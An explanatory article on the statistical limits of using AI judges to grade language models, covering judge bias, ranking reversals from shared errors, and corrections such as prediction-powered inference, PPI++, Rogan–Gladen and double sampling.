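# How many ground-truth labels can an AI judge replace? Statistical limits on evaluating models with weaker judges

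## Evaluating a model with an AI judge, and why raw verdicts mislead

An AI judge is a language model that grades another AI model's outputs, for example by marking exam answers or choosing the better of two chatbot replies. Evaluators would prefer verdicts from experts or careful human readers, but those are slow and expensive to collect, while a judge can grade thousands of outputs cheaply. The judge also makes mistakes, and these do not cancel out over a large sample, so evaluators collect a small number of trusted verdicts, called ground-truth labels, and use them to correct the judge's results. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) proved in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that a judge no more accurate than the model it grades can at best halve the number of randomly drawn labels needed.

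The practice has usually been called "LLM-as-a-judge" (LLM for large language model) since 2023. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) tested OpenAI's GPT-4 as a substitute for human graders in finding out which chatbots people prefer, because human grading was "exceptionally slow and costly". GPT-4's choices matched human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as two humans agreed with each other. Evaluators still often cite a similar agreement rate to justify using a judge.

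Expert labels have not become easier to get, and price is not the only difficulty. *EuroExec* (2026) is a benchmark of executive decision tasks with human graders. Once its organisers lose access to those particular experts, they cannot add a newer model without repeating the whole study.

### The quantities involved

A model answers prompts from some source, and each output is either good or bad by the evaluator's standard. The model's true score, b, is the share of its outputs that are good. Many evaluations fit this yes-or-no form. In question answering, an output is good if it matches the correct answer. In a pairwise comparison, an output is good if a human prefers it to another model's reply to the same prompt, so b is a win rate. In safety testing, the prompts are designed to provoke harmful behaviour, and an output is good if it is safe.

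The judge passes or fails each output. Two numbers describe how well it does this for a given model. Sensitivity, p, is the share of truly good outputs that the judge passes. Specificity, q, is the share of truly bad outputs that it fails. Dorner and colleagues point out that this description also fits crowdworkers standing in for experts.

Now suppose a model is right 90% of the time, and the judge gets the verdict right on 90% of its correct outputs and 90% of its wrong ones, so that b = p = q = 0.9. Out of 1,000 outputs, the expected counts are:

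| | Judge passes | Judge fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good outputs | 810 | 90 | 900 |
| Bad outputs | 10 | 90 | 100 |
| Total | 820 | 180 | 1,000 |

The judge gives the model a score of 82%, although its true score is 90%. Of the model's 1,000 outputs, 900 are good and 100 are bad. The judge is wrong about 10% of each group, so it fails 90 good outputs but passes only 10 bad ones.

Two formulas summarise the table. Agreement is the share of outputs on which judge and ground truth give the same verdict:

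agreement = bp + (1 − b)q = 0.81 + 0.09 = 0.90

Judge bias is the judge's average score for the model minus the model's true score. It equals the share of outputs wrongly passed minus the share wrongly failed:

judge bias = (1 − q)(1 − b) − (1 − p)b = 0.01 − 0.09 = −0.08

The bias depends on the model's true score as well as the judge. With the same p and q, a model with a true score of 50% would get 50%, and a model with a true score of 30% would get 34%. This judge overstates scores below 50% and understates scores above 50%.

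### Bias, variance and standard error

An estimate of the true score can be off because of bias or variance. If we repeated the whole evaluation many times with fresh random samples, the bias would be the average error of the estimates. The variance would be their average squared distance from their own mean, which measures how widely they scatter. The standard error is the square root of the variance, so it has the same units as the score. With a reasonably large sample, about 95% of estimates fall within two standard errors of their mean.

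When a share p is estimated from n randomly drawn yes-or-no verdicts, the variance of the estimate is p(1 − p)/n. Collecting more verdicts reduces this variance but does not reduce bias.

Suppose the evaluator in the example has 200 ground-truth labels and 10,000 judge verdicts. An estimate from the labels alone is centered on the correct value of 90%, with a standard error of √(0.9 × 0.1 / 200), or 2.1 percentage points. Using the verdicts alone reduces the standard error to √(0.82 × 0.18 / 10,000), or about 0.4 points, but centers the estimate on the wrong value, 82%. The resulting 95% interval would run from roughly 81% to 83%. The root-mean-square error, which combines bias and variance, is about 8 points for the 10,000 raw verdicts, the same as for 14 labels.

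Statisticians working on this problem call the judge's raw average the naive estimator. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, describes it as systematically biased, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) adds that evaluators typically publish it without a confidence interval. An interval alone would not have helped in the example, because it would have been a narrow band around the wrong number.

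A judge can also look reliable because it repeats itself. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) describes two judges in production use whose verdicts were almost perfectly repeatable (test–retest reliability above 0.95) but had a severe position bias, meaning that they depended on which of two answers came first. Earlier, when Zheng and colleagues swapped the order of two similar answers, GPT-4 gave consistent verdicts only 65% of the time, and Anthropic's Claude-v1 only 24%. Some other biases have faded. In 2023, padding an answer with a rephrased copy of its own list fooled two of three judges in 91% of cases, whereas *Reliability without Validity* reports a preference for longer answers below 0.011 across its judges, at least under the one pairwise grading instruction it used.

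### High agreement does not protect a ranking

Evaluators often care less about the exact score than about which model is better. A bias that is the same for every model doesn't change the ranking, because it shifts all the scores together. *SecRespond* (2026), a benchmark of AI agents that respond to security breaches, comes close to this case. Its three judges differed in strictness, and any two of them gave the same score on only 72% to 75% of the graded checkpoints, yet the models ranked the same whichever judge was used. A bias common to all three judges could also explain this, but a security expert who graded a sample of the checkpoints blind came within one point of the judges on 98% of them.

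A judge with a high agreement rate can still give a biased score. Each disagreement is either a wrong pass or a wrong fail. Agreement depends on the sum of their shares, while bias is the share of wrong passes minus the share of wrong fails. At agreement r, a share 1 − r of the verdicts are wrong, so the bias is +(1 − r) if all the errors are wrong passes and −(1 − r) if all are wrong fails. Both extremes are possible for most models. The first requires b ≤ r, because wrong passes cannot exceed the share of bad outputs, 1 − b, and the second requires 1 − b ≤ r, because wrong fails cannot exceed the share of good outputs, b.

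A judge might overstate one model's score by 1 − r and understate another's by the same amount. Without further assumptions, it is therefore guaranteed to rank two models correctly only if their true scores differ by more than 2(1 − r). Dorner and colleagues report 85% agreement between GPT-4 and expert graders on MT-Bench, a set of open-ended chatbot questions. At that rate, the gap must exceed 30 points. For example, two models might have true scores of 80% and 60%. If the judge's errors on the better model are all wrong fails and its errors on the worse one are all wrong passes, it will score them 65% and 75%. Leading models usually differ by a few points at most, so guaranteeing their order would require more than 99% agreement on each model.

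This is a worst case, and real judges will usually do better. But high agreement is also weak evidence of a judge's quality, because it is easy to reach. For the model that is right 90% of the time, a judge that passed every output would reach 90% agreement without distinguishing correct outputs from incorrect ones. *Reliability without Validity* found that raw agreement overstates a judge's ability to tell good from bad by tens of percentage points, and recommends correcting it for chance.

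Some judges are this lenient. Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Consensus*, found that language models recognised more than 96% of valid outputs but fewer than 25% of invalid ones. With p = 0.96 and q = 0.25, a model with a true score of 90% gives agreement of 89% and a reported score of 94%, which looks respectable. But a model with a true score of 50% gets a reported score of 85.5%, so the judge shrinks a 40-point gap between the two models to about 8 points. Judges can also be harsher than humans. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) cites work in which language models gave essays lower marks than human graders did.

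### A judge that reverses the order

In these last examples, the gap shrinks but doesn't disappear, because p and q are the same for every model. In practice, they can differ between models. For example, an evaluator without an answer key for a multiple-choice test can use the judge's own answers as the key. Dorner and colleagues proved that this can exactly reverse a ranking.

Suppose each question has two possible answers and the judge has accuracy a. Every model in a group is strictly better than the judge, meaning it correctly answers all the questions the judge gets right and some that the judge gets wrong. Let b be the accuracy of one of these models.

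- On the share a of questions where the judge is right, the model gives the same answer and passes.
- On the remaining questions the judge is wrong. If the model is right, its answer differs from the judge's and it fails. If the model is wrong too, it must have chosen the same wrong answer, because there are only two, and it passes.
- All the model's errors fall among the judge's errors, so these undeserved passes make up a share 1 − b of all questions.

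The judged score is therefore a + (1 − b), so each additional point of true accuracy lowers the model's judged score by one point. With a judge that is right 80% of the time, models with true scores of 85%, 90% and 95% get judged scores of 95%, 90% and 85%, and a perfect model would get 80%.

The assumption of strict superiority is an idealisation, but a reasonable one. Dorner and colleagues base it on Mania and Sra's finding that when one classifier beats another on real data, it is mostly right wherever the weaker one is right. With more than two options, two models that are both wrong might choose different answers, so let c be the chance that they choose the same one. The judged score becomes a + c(1 − b), and the order still reverses as long as c is about the same for all the models.

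Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often models make the same mistakes. They used 71 models' answers to 14,042 questions on HELM, a leaderboard run at Stanford. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with one third if they had guessed randomly among the wrong options. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models and more answer options, the figures were 42% and 13%. Errors overlapped more between models from the same company, and also between more accurate models, even from different companies. Using a better judge from another company therefore doesn't reliably avoid shared errors. The subtitle of *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (September 2026), "Cheaper, Faster, and Wrong in the Same Places", suggests that the overlap persists.

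### Accurate judges, scrambled rankings

Dorner and colleagues tried the answer-key method on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge with four options per question. In one demonstration, GPT-4, with 84% accuracy, graded Anthropic's Claude Sonnet and improved versions of it, which they simulated by correcting some of its wrong answers to add 5 or 10 points of accuracy. A correction raises the judged score only if GPT-4 also answered the question correctly, and lowers it if GPT-4 gave the same wrong answer as Claude. GPT-4 is less accurate than every version of Claude in the comparison, but it gets the highest judged score because it always agrees with its own answers.

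The other demonstration used real models. Dorner and colleagues report that Meta's Llama-3 70B, with 79% accuracy, graded the ten models that led the HELM ranking for MMLU in July 2024, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. The order changed a great deal, though it was not fully reversed. All of these models are long out of date, but the mechanism depends only on the judge sharing mistakes with the models it grades and missing questions that they get right.

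Kim and colleagues saw the same pattern more broadly. They used each company's most accurate model as a judge, and every judge overstated the accuracy of models weaker than itself, especially those from its own company, and understated the accuracy of stronger ones. This bias is especially a problem when an older model grades a newer one, because it shrinks or reverses the differences between the strongest models.

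### A worse judge that keeps the order

For contrast, Dorner and colleagues built an artificial judge that gave the correct MMLU answer only 60% of the time and otherwise picked a wrong option at random. This judge preserved the models' ranking almost perfectly.

This judge passes a correct answer with probability 0.6. It passes a wrong answer only if it picks the same one of three wrong options, which has probability 0.4/3, or about 0.13. A model with true score b therefore gets about 0.13 + 0.47b, so models with true scores of 88% and 80% get roughly 54% and 51%. These figures are some 30 points too low, which makes them unusable as estimates of the true scores, but a better model always has a higher expected score because the judge's chance of error does not depend on which model gave the answer.

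Random errors in the labels make a larger sample necessary. Dorner and Hardt (2024) worked out how much larger in *Don't Label Twice*, for questions with two possible answers. If each label is right with probability a, independently of the models' own errors, a true gap of ε between two models shrinks to (2a − 1)ε on average, and keeps its sign whenever a is above one half. At a = 0.6, a gap of 5 points becomes a gap of 1 point, while the scatter per question stays nearly the same, so the evaluator needs about 25 times as many questions to detect the gap as reliably. That may be affordable when the labels are cheap.

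In their more general formula, which allows the judge's errors to depend on the models, only questions that exactly one of the two models gets right can affect the comparison. Suppose the better model alone is right on 8% of questions and the worse model alone on 3%, for a true gap of 5 points. A judge that is right on 60% of both groups reports an average gap of 0.2 × 8 − 0.2 × 3 = 1 point, in the right direction. If the judge's accuracy rises to 90% only on the questions that the worse model alone gets right, the average gap becomes 0.2 × 8 − 0.8 × 3 = −0.8 points, so the judge favors the worse model even though it makes fewer mistakes than before.

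Dorner and Hardt, who had human annotators in mind, regard errors that systematically favour the worse classifier as unusual. The HELM results suggest that such errors are closer to the norm when AI judges grade models stronger than themselves. An evaluator cannot tell from the verdicts alone whether a judge's errors systematically favour the worse model, so Kim and colleagues advise calibrating the error rates of every pair of model and judge against ground-truth data.

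## Correcting the judge with a small labelled sample

An evaluator who has ground-truth labels for some of a model's outputs can measure the judge's bias on that model and subtract it from the judge's average. The usual method is prediction-powered inference (PPI). Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues designed it in *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) for scientists who have a few trusted measurements and many machine predictions of the same quantity. In model evaluation, the labels are the measurements and the judge's verdicts are the predictions.

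### The procedure

Let y be an output's label, 1 for good and 0 for bad, and let v be the judge's verdict on that output, 1 for pass and 0 for fail.

1. Draw n of the model's outputs at random and obtain a ground-truth label for each.
2. Run the judge on these n outputs and on N further outputs from the same model.
3. Average the verdicts over the N judge-only outputs.
4. For each labelled output, compute the gap y − v, and average the gaps.
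5. Add the two averages. The sum is the PPI estimate of the true score.
6. Compute the standard error, √(variance of the verdicts / N + variance of the gaps / n). The 95% interval is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors.

Suppose the evaluator in the running example draws 200 outputs and finds 178 of them good. The judge wrongly fails 22 of these outputs and wrongly passes 2, so it understates the sample's pass rate by (22 − 2)/200, or 10 percentage points. Adding this to the judge's 82% pass rate on the 10,000 judge-only outputs gives a PPI estimate of 92%, with a 95% interval from 87.3% to 96.7%. This interval contains the true score of 90%, unlike the interval from the raw verdicts.

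The new interval is much wider because the evaluator estimates the judge's bias from only 200 outputs. Correcting the score by 10 points but keeping the narrow interval from the raw verdicts would be a mistake.

### Why a bad judge does no lasting harm

On average, step 3 gives the judge's pass rate for this model, and step 4 gives the true score minus that pass rate. Adding the two cancels the pass rate and leaves the true score, so the estimate is unbiased whatever the judge's sensitivity and specificity are, and the evaluator doesn't need to know them.

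If a judge passes everything, v is always 1, and the PPI estimate is exactly the average of the labels. If a judge decides by coin flip, the estimate still centres on 90%, but its standard error is 4.2 points, which is twice that of the 200 labels alone and about what 52 labels would give without a judge.

The judge-only outputs and the labelled outputs are separate random samples, so their variances add:

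variance of the PPI estimate = Var(v)/N + Var(y − v)/n

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) derives the variance of the gap for yes-or-no verdicts as the share of outputs on which judge and label disagree, minus the square of the judge bias. In the running example this is 0.10 − 0.08² = 0.0936. A constant bias doesn't affect the corrected estimate, because the correction removes it. At a given rate of disagreement, a judge whose errors all go in one direction is slightly more useful than one whose errors are balanced, because its gaps vary less.

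The standard errors for the running example are:

- labels alone: 0.0212
- PPI: √(0.1476/10,000 + 0.0936/200) = 0.0220

Adding 10,000 verdicts from a judge that agrees with the labels 90% of the time has made the estimate slightly worse. Averaging the verdicts over all 10,200 outputs, including the labelled ones, lowers the standard error to 0.0216, which is still higher than without the judge. The model is wrong on 10% of its outputs and the judge disagrees with the labels on 10%, so the gap between verdict and label varies about as much as the label does. More verdicts would hardly help, because the labelled sample accounts for 97% of the variance.

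### How much weight to give the judge

The remedy is to apply only part of the judge's correction. Let ȳ and v̄ be the average label and the average verdict in the labelled sample, and let V̄ be the average verdict on the judge-only outputs. The PPI estimate is V̄ + (ȳ − v̄), which is the same as ȳ + (V̄ − v̄). A tuning weight λ generalises it:

estimate = ȳ + λ(V̄ − v̄)

The estimate does not use the judge when λ = 0, and it is plain PPI when λ = 1. V̄ and v̄ have the same expected value, so the bracketed term is zero on average and the estimate is unbiased for any λ fixed in advance.

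In this form, the labels provide the estimate, and the judge's verdicts adjust it for chance differences between the labelled outputs and the rest. In the sample above, the judge passed 79% of the labelled outputs and 82% of the others. The labelled sample probably contained more than its share of bad outputs, so its average label, 89%, is probably too low. Statisticians call a quantity used like this a control variate. It is correlated with the quantity of interest and its average is known precisely, so its deviation from that average in a small sample indicates whether the sample's estimate is probably too high or too low.

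Plain PPI adds the full 3-point difference to the labels' average, which is too much. In the running example, 98.8% of the outputs that the judge passes are good (810 of 820), but so are 50% of those it fails (90 of 180). If the labelled sample's pass rate is 3 points too low, this suggests that its share of good outputs is too low by only about 3 × (0.988 − 0.50), or 1.5 points.

The same answer comes from minimising the variance. For a fixed λ it is

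Var(y)/n + λ² Var(v)(1/n + 1/N) − 2λ Cov(y, v)/n

where Cov(y, v) is the covariance of label and verdict, the average product of their deviations from their means. The expression is a parabola in λ. Setting its derivative to zero gives the best weight:

λ* = Cov(y, v) / [(1 + n/N) Var(v)]

In the running example, the covariance is 0.81 − 0.9 × 0.82 = 0.072 and the variance of the verdicts is 0.82 × 0.18 = 0.1476, so λ* = 0.072 / (1.02 × 0.1476) = 0.48. With this weight, the standard error falls to 0.0167, which would take about 324 labels to match without a judge.

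The variance is a parabola in λ, symmetric around its minimum at λ*, so plain PPI (λ = 1) beats labels alone (λ = 0) only if λ* is above one half. In the example, λ* is just below one half. Dorner and colleagues show that the variance at λ* cannot exceed that of the labels alone, since λ = 0 is always an option.

The evaluator has to estimate λ* from the labelled sample. In the draw above the fitted weight is 0.45, and the three methods give:

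| | Estimate from this draw | 95% interval | Standard error over many draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels alone | 89.0% | 84.7–93.3% | 2.12 points |
| Plain PPI | 92.0% | 87.3–96.7% | 2.20 points |
| PPI with fitted weight | 90.4% | 86.9–93.8% | about 1.67 points |

A moderate number of judge verdicts is enough to get most of the gain. With the best weight, the standard error is 0.0190 with 200 judge-only outputs and would be 0.0166 with infinitely many, barely below the figure for 10,000.

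### From word-overlap metrics to AI judges

The statistical method is older than AI judges. Angelopoulos and colleagues trace their formula for an average to the "difference estimator" in survey sampling. *The price of debiasing automatic metrics in natural language evaluation* (Chaganty, Mussmann and Liang, 2018) applied control variates to the evaluation of language systems, and its version already included the weight. Instead of an AI judge, it used automatic metrics such as ROUGE, which scores a text by how many words it shares with a reference text.

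They collected about 10,000 human judgements of machine-written news summaries and answers to questions. For the same precision, using the metrics reduced the cost of evaluation by only 7% to 13% compared with human judgements alone. The main reason was that word overlap is a poor guide to whether a particular answer is right. For one question-answering system, the correlation between ROUGE and human judgement was 0.31. Of the distinct answers in the study, 56% were correct but had a ROUGE score below 0.5, including a good definition of onomatopoeia that used different words from the reference.

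Chaganty and colleagues proved that no unbiased estimator using the same metric and the same human judgements has a lower worst-case variance than theirs. Saving more labels therefore required a better metric or less noisy human judgements. For most of their questions, different people's ratings of the same output varied about as much as the outputs varied in quality. Without that noise, the existing metrics would have made each human judgement worth 1.4 to 1.7 judgements used without a metric. With a perfect metric and the noise left in, each would have been worth 2.4 to 7.3. Asking people to correct a summary instead of rating it on a scale cut the relative noise to about a third, but raised the price of a judgement from $0.15 to $0.40.

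Angelopoulos and colleagues used no weight in their 2023 method, which corresponds to λ = 1. Their contribution was a general way to compute valid confidence intervals for medians and regression coefficients as well as averages, treating the predictor as a black box. Later that year, Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023) added the weight in *PPI++*, calling it "power tuning", because plain PPI could do worse than ignoring the predictions. They proved that with large samples the tuned version is essentially never worse than plain PPI or labels alone. Dorner and colleagues note that the tuned version is equivalent to the 2018 method when estimating a model's score.

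### Judges that give grades

Many judges give a grade, say from 1 to 5, instead of a pass or a fail. The formulas above still apply, but using a single weight means assuming that each step up the scale raises the chance of a good output by the same amount.

Chen and colleagues show that the best estimate replaces λ times the grade with the expected label at that grade, which is the share of outputs with that grade that are good. The evaluator estimates these shares from the labelled sample, averages them over the judge-only outputs, and adds the average gap between actual and expected labels in the labelled sample. Plain PPI in effect uses the judge's grade itself as the expected label, and PPI++ models the expected label as a straight-line function of the grade.

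Suppose a judge gives each of five grades to a fifth of the outputs. Half of the outputs with grade 1 are good, and so are all the outputs with higher grades, for a true score of 90%. The best straight-line fit raises the predicted share of good outputs by 10 points per grade, although the true share rises only between grades 1 and 2. With 200 labels and 10,000 judge-only outputs, the straight-line weight gives a standard error of 1.88 points, which would take 256 labels to match without the judge. Using the true share of good outputs at each grade lowers the standard error to 1.59 points, equivalent to 354 labels. The two methods are the same for pass-or-fail verdicts, because a straight line can pass through any two points. Chen and colleagues prove that PPI++ with the best weight reaches the lowest possible variance in that case when samples are large.

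The more flexible the curve, the more labels it takes to fit. A curve fitted to the labelled sample will also fit the noise in that sample, so the gaps will look smaller there than they are elsewhere. Setting some labels aside for fitting avoids this, but those labels then can't be used to measure the gap. *Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference* (Zrnic and Candès, 2023) uses every label for both fitting and measuring. It divides the labels into parts, measures the gap on each part with a predictor fitted to the others, and combines the results. This method detected real effects more reliably than setting labels aside, and its intervals varied less between runs.

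### What goes wrong with few labels

The guarantees for PPI and PPI++ rely on large-sample approximations. In the running example, suppose the evaluator has only 15 labels. The judge and the ground truth disagree on 10% of outputs, so there is a 21% chance (0.9 to the power of 15) that they agree on all 15. If they do, every measured gap is zero, so plain PPI makes no correction and adds no uncertainty for the bias estimate. It gives 82% plus or minus 0.8 points, the same misleading interval as the raw verdicts.

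The tuned estimate can fail in a similar way. The 15 labelled outputs also have a 21% chance of all being good, in which case the labels don't vary, the fitted weight is zero, and the interval shrinks to a single point at 100%. With 30 labels, each of these failures has a probability of about 4%.

A less extreme problem is that the fitted weight is noisy. Eyre and Madras (2024), in *Regression for the Mean*, found that with very few labels PPI++ can do worse than using the labels alone. Earlier studies missed this because they mostly used 200 labels or more. Eyre and Madras were thinking of developers who want to measure many behaviours, such as how often a model refuses a request, but can label only a handful of outputs for each.

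Their explanation is that, apart from the factor 1 + n/N, the best weight is the slope of an ordinary regression of labels on verdicts, and such slopes are unstable in small samples. They therefore borrowed two standard remedies. The first, ridge regression, adds a positive constant to the variance in the denominator of the weight:

λ = Cov(y, v) / [Var(v) + α]

This pulls the weight towards zero, so a chance correlation in a small sample has less effect. The evaluator chooses α by cross-validation, trying several values and keeping the one that best predicts labels left out of the fit. The second remedy replaces the straight line with an S-shaped curve, which suits a label that can only be 0 or 1. In tests on scientific datasets, including galaxy images and deforestation records, both remedies did as well as or better than using the labels alone.

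Fitting the weight to the same labels it adjusts also introduces a small bias. Chaganty and colleagues showed that this bias shrinks in proportion to 1/n, whereas the standard error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so the bias is negligible with hundreds of labels but can matter with a dozen.

### The evalstats simulations

*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, September 2026) is the most extensive test of these corrections on small samples. It presents evalstats, an open-source Python package that applies PPI to confidence intervals and nine common significance tests.

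Unlike the ridge version, evalstats pulls the fitted weight towards a target estimated from the data, because Arawjo found that pulling it towards 0 wastes a good judge and pulling it towards 1 lets a poor judge do harm. To set the target, evalstats resamples the labelled outputs 800 times, refits the weight each time, and takes the share of resamples in which the weight is at least one half. The final weight combines the fitted weight and the target. With n labels, the fitted weight counts for n/(n + 20) of the total, which is 43% with 15 labels, 60% with 30 and 91% with 200. The package also widens the interval to allow for uncertainty in the weight. With a very good judge, the method can be slightly less sensitive than ordinary PPI++.

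To test the corrections, Arawjo simulated comparisons between groups of outputs that were equally good on average, so that any significant difference was a false positive. The scenarios varied the number of outputs, the number of labels (15, 30 or 80), the judge's random error, and the size of its bias. In some of them the judge favoured one group. Each test went through 2,046 scenarios with randomly chosen labels, 200 times each, at a significance level that should give 5% false positives. Arawjo then repeated the exercise with verdicts from real AI judges on four datasets. The ranges below cover the nine tests:

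| | False positives, uncorrected | False positives, corrected | Worst single scenario, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated judges | 15–17% | 4.4–5.3% | 10–12.5% |
| Real judges | 57–97% | 4.3–5.9% | 8–12.5% |

Even a perfectly calibrated test would probably show a rate of about 11% in at least one of the 2,046 scenarios, because each was repeated only 200 times, so the worst scenarios are less alarming than they look. The uncorrected rates for real judges are so high because the setup was deliberately harsh. A different judge graded each group, so any difference in strictness between judges looked like a difference in quality. The simulated rates in the table come from graded scores. Arawjo checked the corrected intervals for pass-or-fail verdicts separately and found that they contained the true value about 95% of the time or more.

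That result required a better interval than the usual one, which extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate. Even without a judge, the usual interval contained the true value in only 69% of simulated evaluations with 15 yes-or-no results, and in 91% of those with 100. The Wilson interval, an older formula that is more accurate for shares near 0% or 100%, contained the true value close to 95% of the time throughout, and evalstats builds its corrected interval on it.

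One of Arawjo's demonstrations uses real essays on four topics by students learning English. Trained human raters had found no significant difference in quality between the topics. The average grade from six AI judges agreed well with the human grades by the usual standards, but the judges were too generous on one topic and slightly harsh on another. A standard test on the uncorrected AI grades found a significant difference between topics (p = 0.0002). After a correction based on 30 human-rated essays per topic, the difference was no longer significant (p = 0.31). Arawjo repeated the correction with 300 different random samples of essays, and 5% of the repeats gave a false positive.

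The package gives no corrected results for fewer than 15 labels, and Arawjo recommends at least 30 for each model or condition. The minimum of 15 is a rough judgement, based partly on these simulations and partly on the findings of Eyre and Madras. It looks low for a model as accurate as the one in the running example, because there is a 21% chance that 15 labels would include no judge errors. At the time of publication, evalstats had no safeguard against this. Arawjo suggests adding two artificial items to the labelled sample, one that the judge wrongly passed and one that it wrongly failed. If all 15 labels agreed with the judge, these items would leave the measured bias at zero but widen the interval from 0.8 points on either side to about 16, enough to include the true score.

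### Conditions for a valid correction

PPI makes no assumptions about how good the judge is, but it assumes that the judge's average error is the same on the labelled outputs as on the unlabelled ones. The evaluator has to meet several requirements for this to hold.

- Choose the outputs to label at random from the same pool as the judge-only outputs. Labelling only the easy or the suspicious ones measures the bias on the wrong outputs, unless the evaluator records the selection probabilities and reweights.
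- Take all the outputs from the model under evaluation, in the same version and with the same settings. If the evaluator in the running example measured the gap on a model with a true score of 50%, where this judge has no bias, and applied it to the model with a true score of 90%, the estimate would stay at 82%.
- Use the same judge with the same prompt and settings throughout. If the provider updates the judge between the labelled sample and the main run, the evaluator should run the new version on both.
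- Keep the labelled sample out of the judge's development. Angelopoulos and colleagues assume a predictor that is independent of the data, and *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) repeats the warning. Arawjo extends it to informal adjustments, such as reading through the disagreements and rewording the judge's prompt. The new prompt will fit those particular outputs better than the rest, so the measured gap will understate the judge's errors. An evaluator who wants to improve the judge should use a separate set of labels.

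## Correcting through the judge's error rates

PPI measures the judge's bias on a model directly. An older method instead estimates the judge's sensitivity and specificity, then calculates the true score that would produce the observed pass rate. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published it in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. The same algebra works for an AI judge, with good outputs in place of infected people and passes in place of positive tests.

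### The Rogan–Gladen formula

The judge passes a share p of the good outputs and a share 1 − q of the bad ones, so its expected pass rate is

pass rate = bp + (1 − b)(1 − q) = (1 − q) + (p + q − 1)b

The factor p + q − 1 is Youden's J, the difference between the judge's pass rate on good outputs and its pass rate on bad ones. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that passes both equally often. A model that is always wrong gets a pass rate of 1 − q, and each additional point of true score raises the pass rate by J points. Solving for b gives the Rogan–Gladen estimate:

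b = (pass rate + q − 1) / J

In the running example this is (0.82 + 0.9 − 1)/0.8 = 0.9, the correct score.

In practice the evaluator has to estimate p from the good outputs in the labelled sample and q from the bad ones. In the draw of 200 labels from the previous section, the judge passed 156 of 178 good outputs and failed 20 of 22 bad ones, so the estimates are 87.6% and 90.9%. The formula gives 0.7291/0.7855, or 92.8%, with a 95% interval from 86.9% to 98.7%. This interval is almost 12 points wide, compared with less than 9 points for the 200 labels alone.

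### Why the estimate is noisy

The division by J magnifies every error in the inputs. If the observed pass rate is off by one point, the estimate moves by 1/J points. An error of one point in p moves it by b/J, and an error of one point in q by (1 − b)/J. About bn of the labels measure p and the other (1 − b)n measure q. Writing V for the expected pass rate, the variance in large samples is

[V(1 − V)/N + b·p(1 − p)/n + (1 − b)·q(1 − q)/n] / J²

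In the running example, the Rogan–Gladen estimate has a standard error of 0.0269 with 200 labels and 10,000 judge-only outputs, and unlimited judge verdicts would only reduce it to 0.0265. The 200 labels alone give a standard error of 0.0212, and 124 labels without a judge would be enough to match the 0.0269.

Fiedler notes that epidemiologists have long warned against using the formula indiscriminately, and cites a 2014 derivation by Lang and Reiczigel in which the variance grows as 1/J². For the lenient judges Jain and colleagues described, with 96% sensitivity and 25% specificity, J is only 0.21. For a model whose true score is 90%, correcting with such a judge and 200 labels would give a standard error of 7.8 points, about what 15 labels would give without a judge.

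With few labels and a weak judge, the formula can fail. Suppose p and q are both 0.6, so that J is 0.2, and the evaluator has labels for 10 good and 10 bad outputs. There is a 24% chance that the estimated J is zero or negative. If it is zero, the formula gives no estimate. If it is negative, a higher pass rate from the judge lowers the estimated share of good outputs.

### Double sampling

Jerzy Neyman introduced a better way to combine the two kinds of measurement, called double sampling, in 1938, before Rogan and Gladen published their method. He designed it for surveys in which the quantity of interest is expensive to measure but a related one is cheap. The surveyor takes the cheap measurement on a large sample and the expensive one on a small part of that sample.

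According to Evans, Guttman and colleagues, Bross showed in 1954 that correcting a proportion biased by misclassified yes-or-no data requires both the false positive rate and the false negative rate. In papers from 1970 to 1972, Tenenbein proposed obtaining these rates by running part of the sample through an infallible classifier.

Swensen (1988) applied Tenenbein's method to Norwegian labour statistics in *Estimating Change in a Proportion by Combining Measurements*. Administrative registers recorded whether each person belonged to the labour force, but some entries were out of date and the definitions differed from the official ones. Quarterly interviews gave accurate answers for a sample. Tenenbein's estimator groups everyone by their register classification, uses the interviews to estimate the true share of each group that is in the labour force, and averages those shares, weighted by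 group size.

In the running example, the judge passed 8,358 of the 10,200 outputs, or 81.94%. Of the labelled outputs, 156 of the 158 that passed were good, and so were 22 of the 42 that failed. The estimate is therefore

0.8194 × 156/158 + 0.1806 × 22/42 = 0.904

PPI with a fitted weight also gave 90.4%. For pass-or-fail verdicts, the two formulas are algebraically identical if the evaluator fits the weight on the labelled sample.

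Swensen also restates Tenenbein's variance formula. In the notation used here it is

variance = b(1 − b) × [(1 − K)/n + K/(n + N)]

Tenenbein called K the reliability coefficient. Swensen identifies it as ρ², the squared correlation between the two classifications. The estimate's variance behaves like a weighted average, with weight K on the variance we would get if every output had a label and weight 1 − K on the variance from the n labelled outputs alone. In the running example, K is 0.072²/(0.09 × 0.1476), or 0.39, and the formula gives a standard error of 0.0167, the same as for tuned PPI.

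With unlimited verdicts, the second term disappears and the variance is 1 − K times that of the labels alone. Without the judge, the evaluator would need 1/(1 − K) times as many labels to get the same variance. Evaluators now use this formula to predict label savings, and it follows from Tenenbein's 1970 result. Swensen's constructed examples show the same pattern for estimates of change between two surveys of different people. With squared correlations of 0.40, 0.51 and 0.77, using the register reduced the variance to 60%, 49% and 23% of its value without the register.

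### Several graders, and imperfect labels

*Three Phase Sampling for Misclassified Binary Data* (Erdem, 1984) extends double sampling by adding an intermediate classifier. To measure crop acreage, for example, surveyors might use satellite data for all locations, aerial photographs for some, and ground checks for fewer still. A cheap judge, an expensive judge and a human expert could form the same kind of sequence. But Erdem assumes that the two fallible classifiers err independently at any given location. Kim and colleagues found that AI judges often share mistakes, so a second judge would usually add less information than Erdem's model predicts.

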